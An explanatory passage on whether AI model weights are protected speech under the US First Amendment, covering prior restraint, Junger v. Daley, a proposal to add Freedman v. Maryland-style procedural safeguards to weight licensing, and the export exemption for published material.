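Meta can refuse Llama to anyone without raising a First Amendment question, because the US Constitution's protection of speech restrains the government, not private companies. If weights count as speech, a law that required developers to get permission before publishing them, or let only approved people receive them, would be a prior restraint, which is a government restriction imposed before the speech takes place. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

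Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the law is unsettled on whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person writes them one by one and nobody can read an argument in them, though researchers do publish and study them to learn how models work. A court might also treat weights as a tool that the government can regulate like other dangerous equipment.

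Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to justify a ban, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. A review of model weights with a firm deadline and clear criteria would be easier to defend than one that let officials delay a release indefinitely.

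The export exemption for published material also reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, according to Harvard Law Review. If Commerce removed the exemption for weights, it could expect a constitutional challenge from developers and perhaps from people who wanted to download the weights. A narrow rule for models shown to be seriously dangerous would have a better chance of surviving than one that required everyone to apply for permission to download a chatbot.
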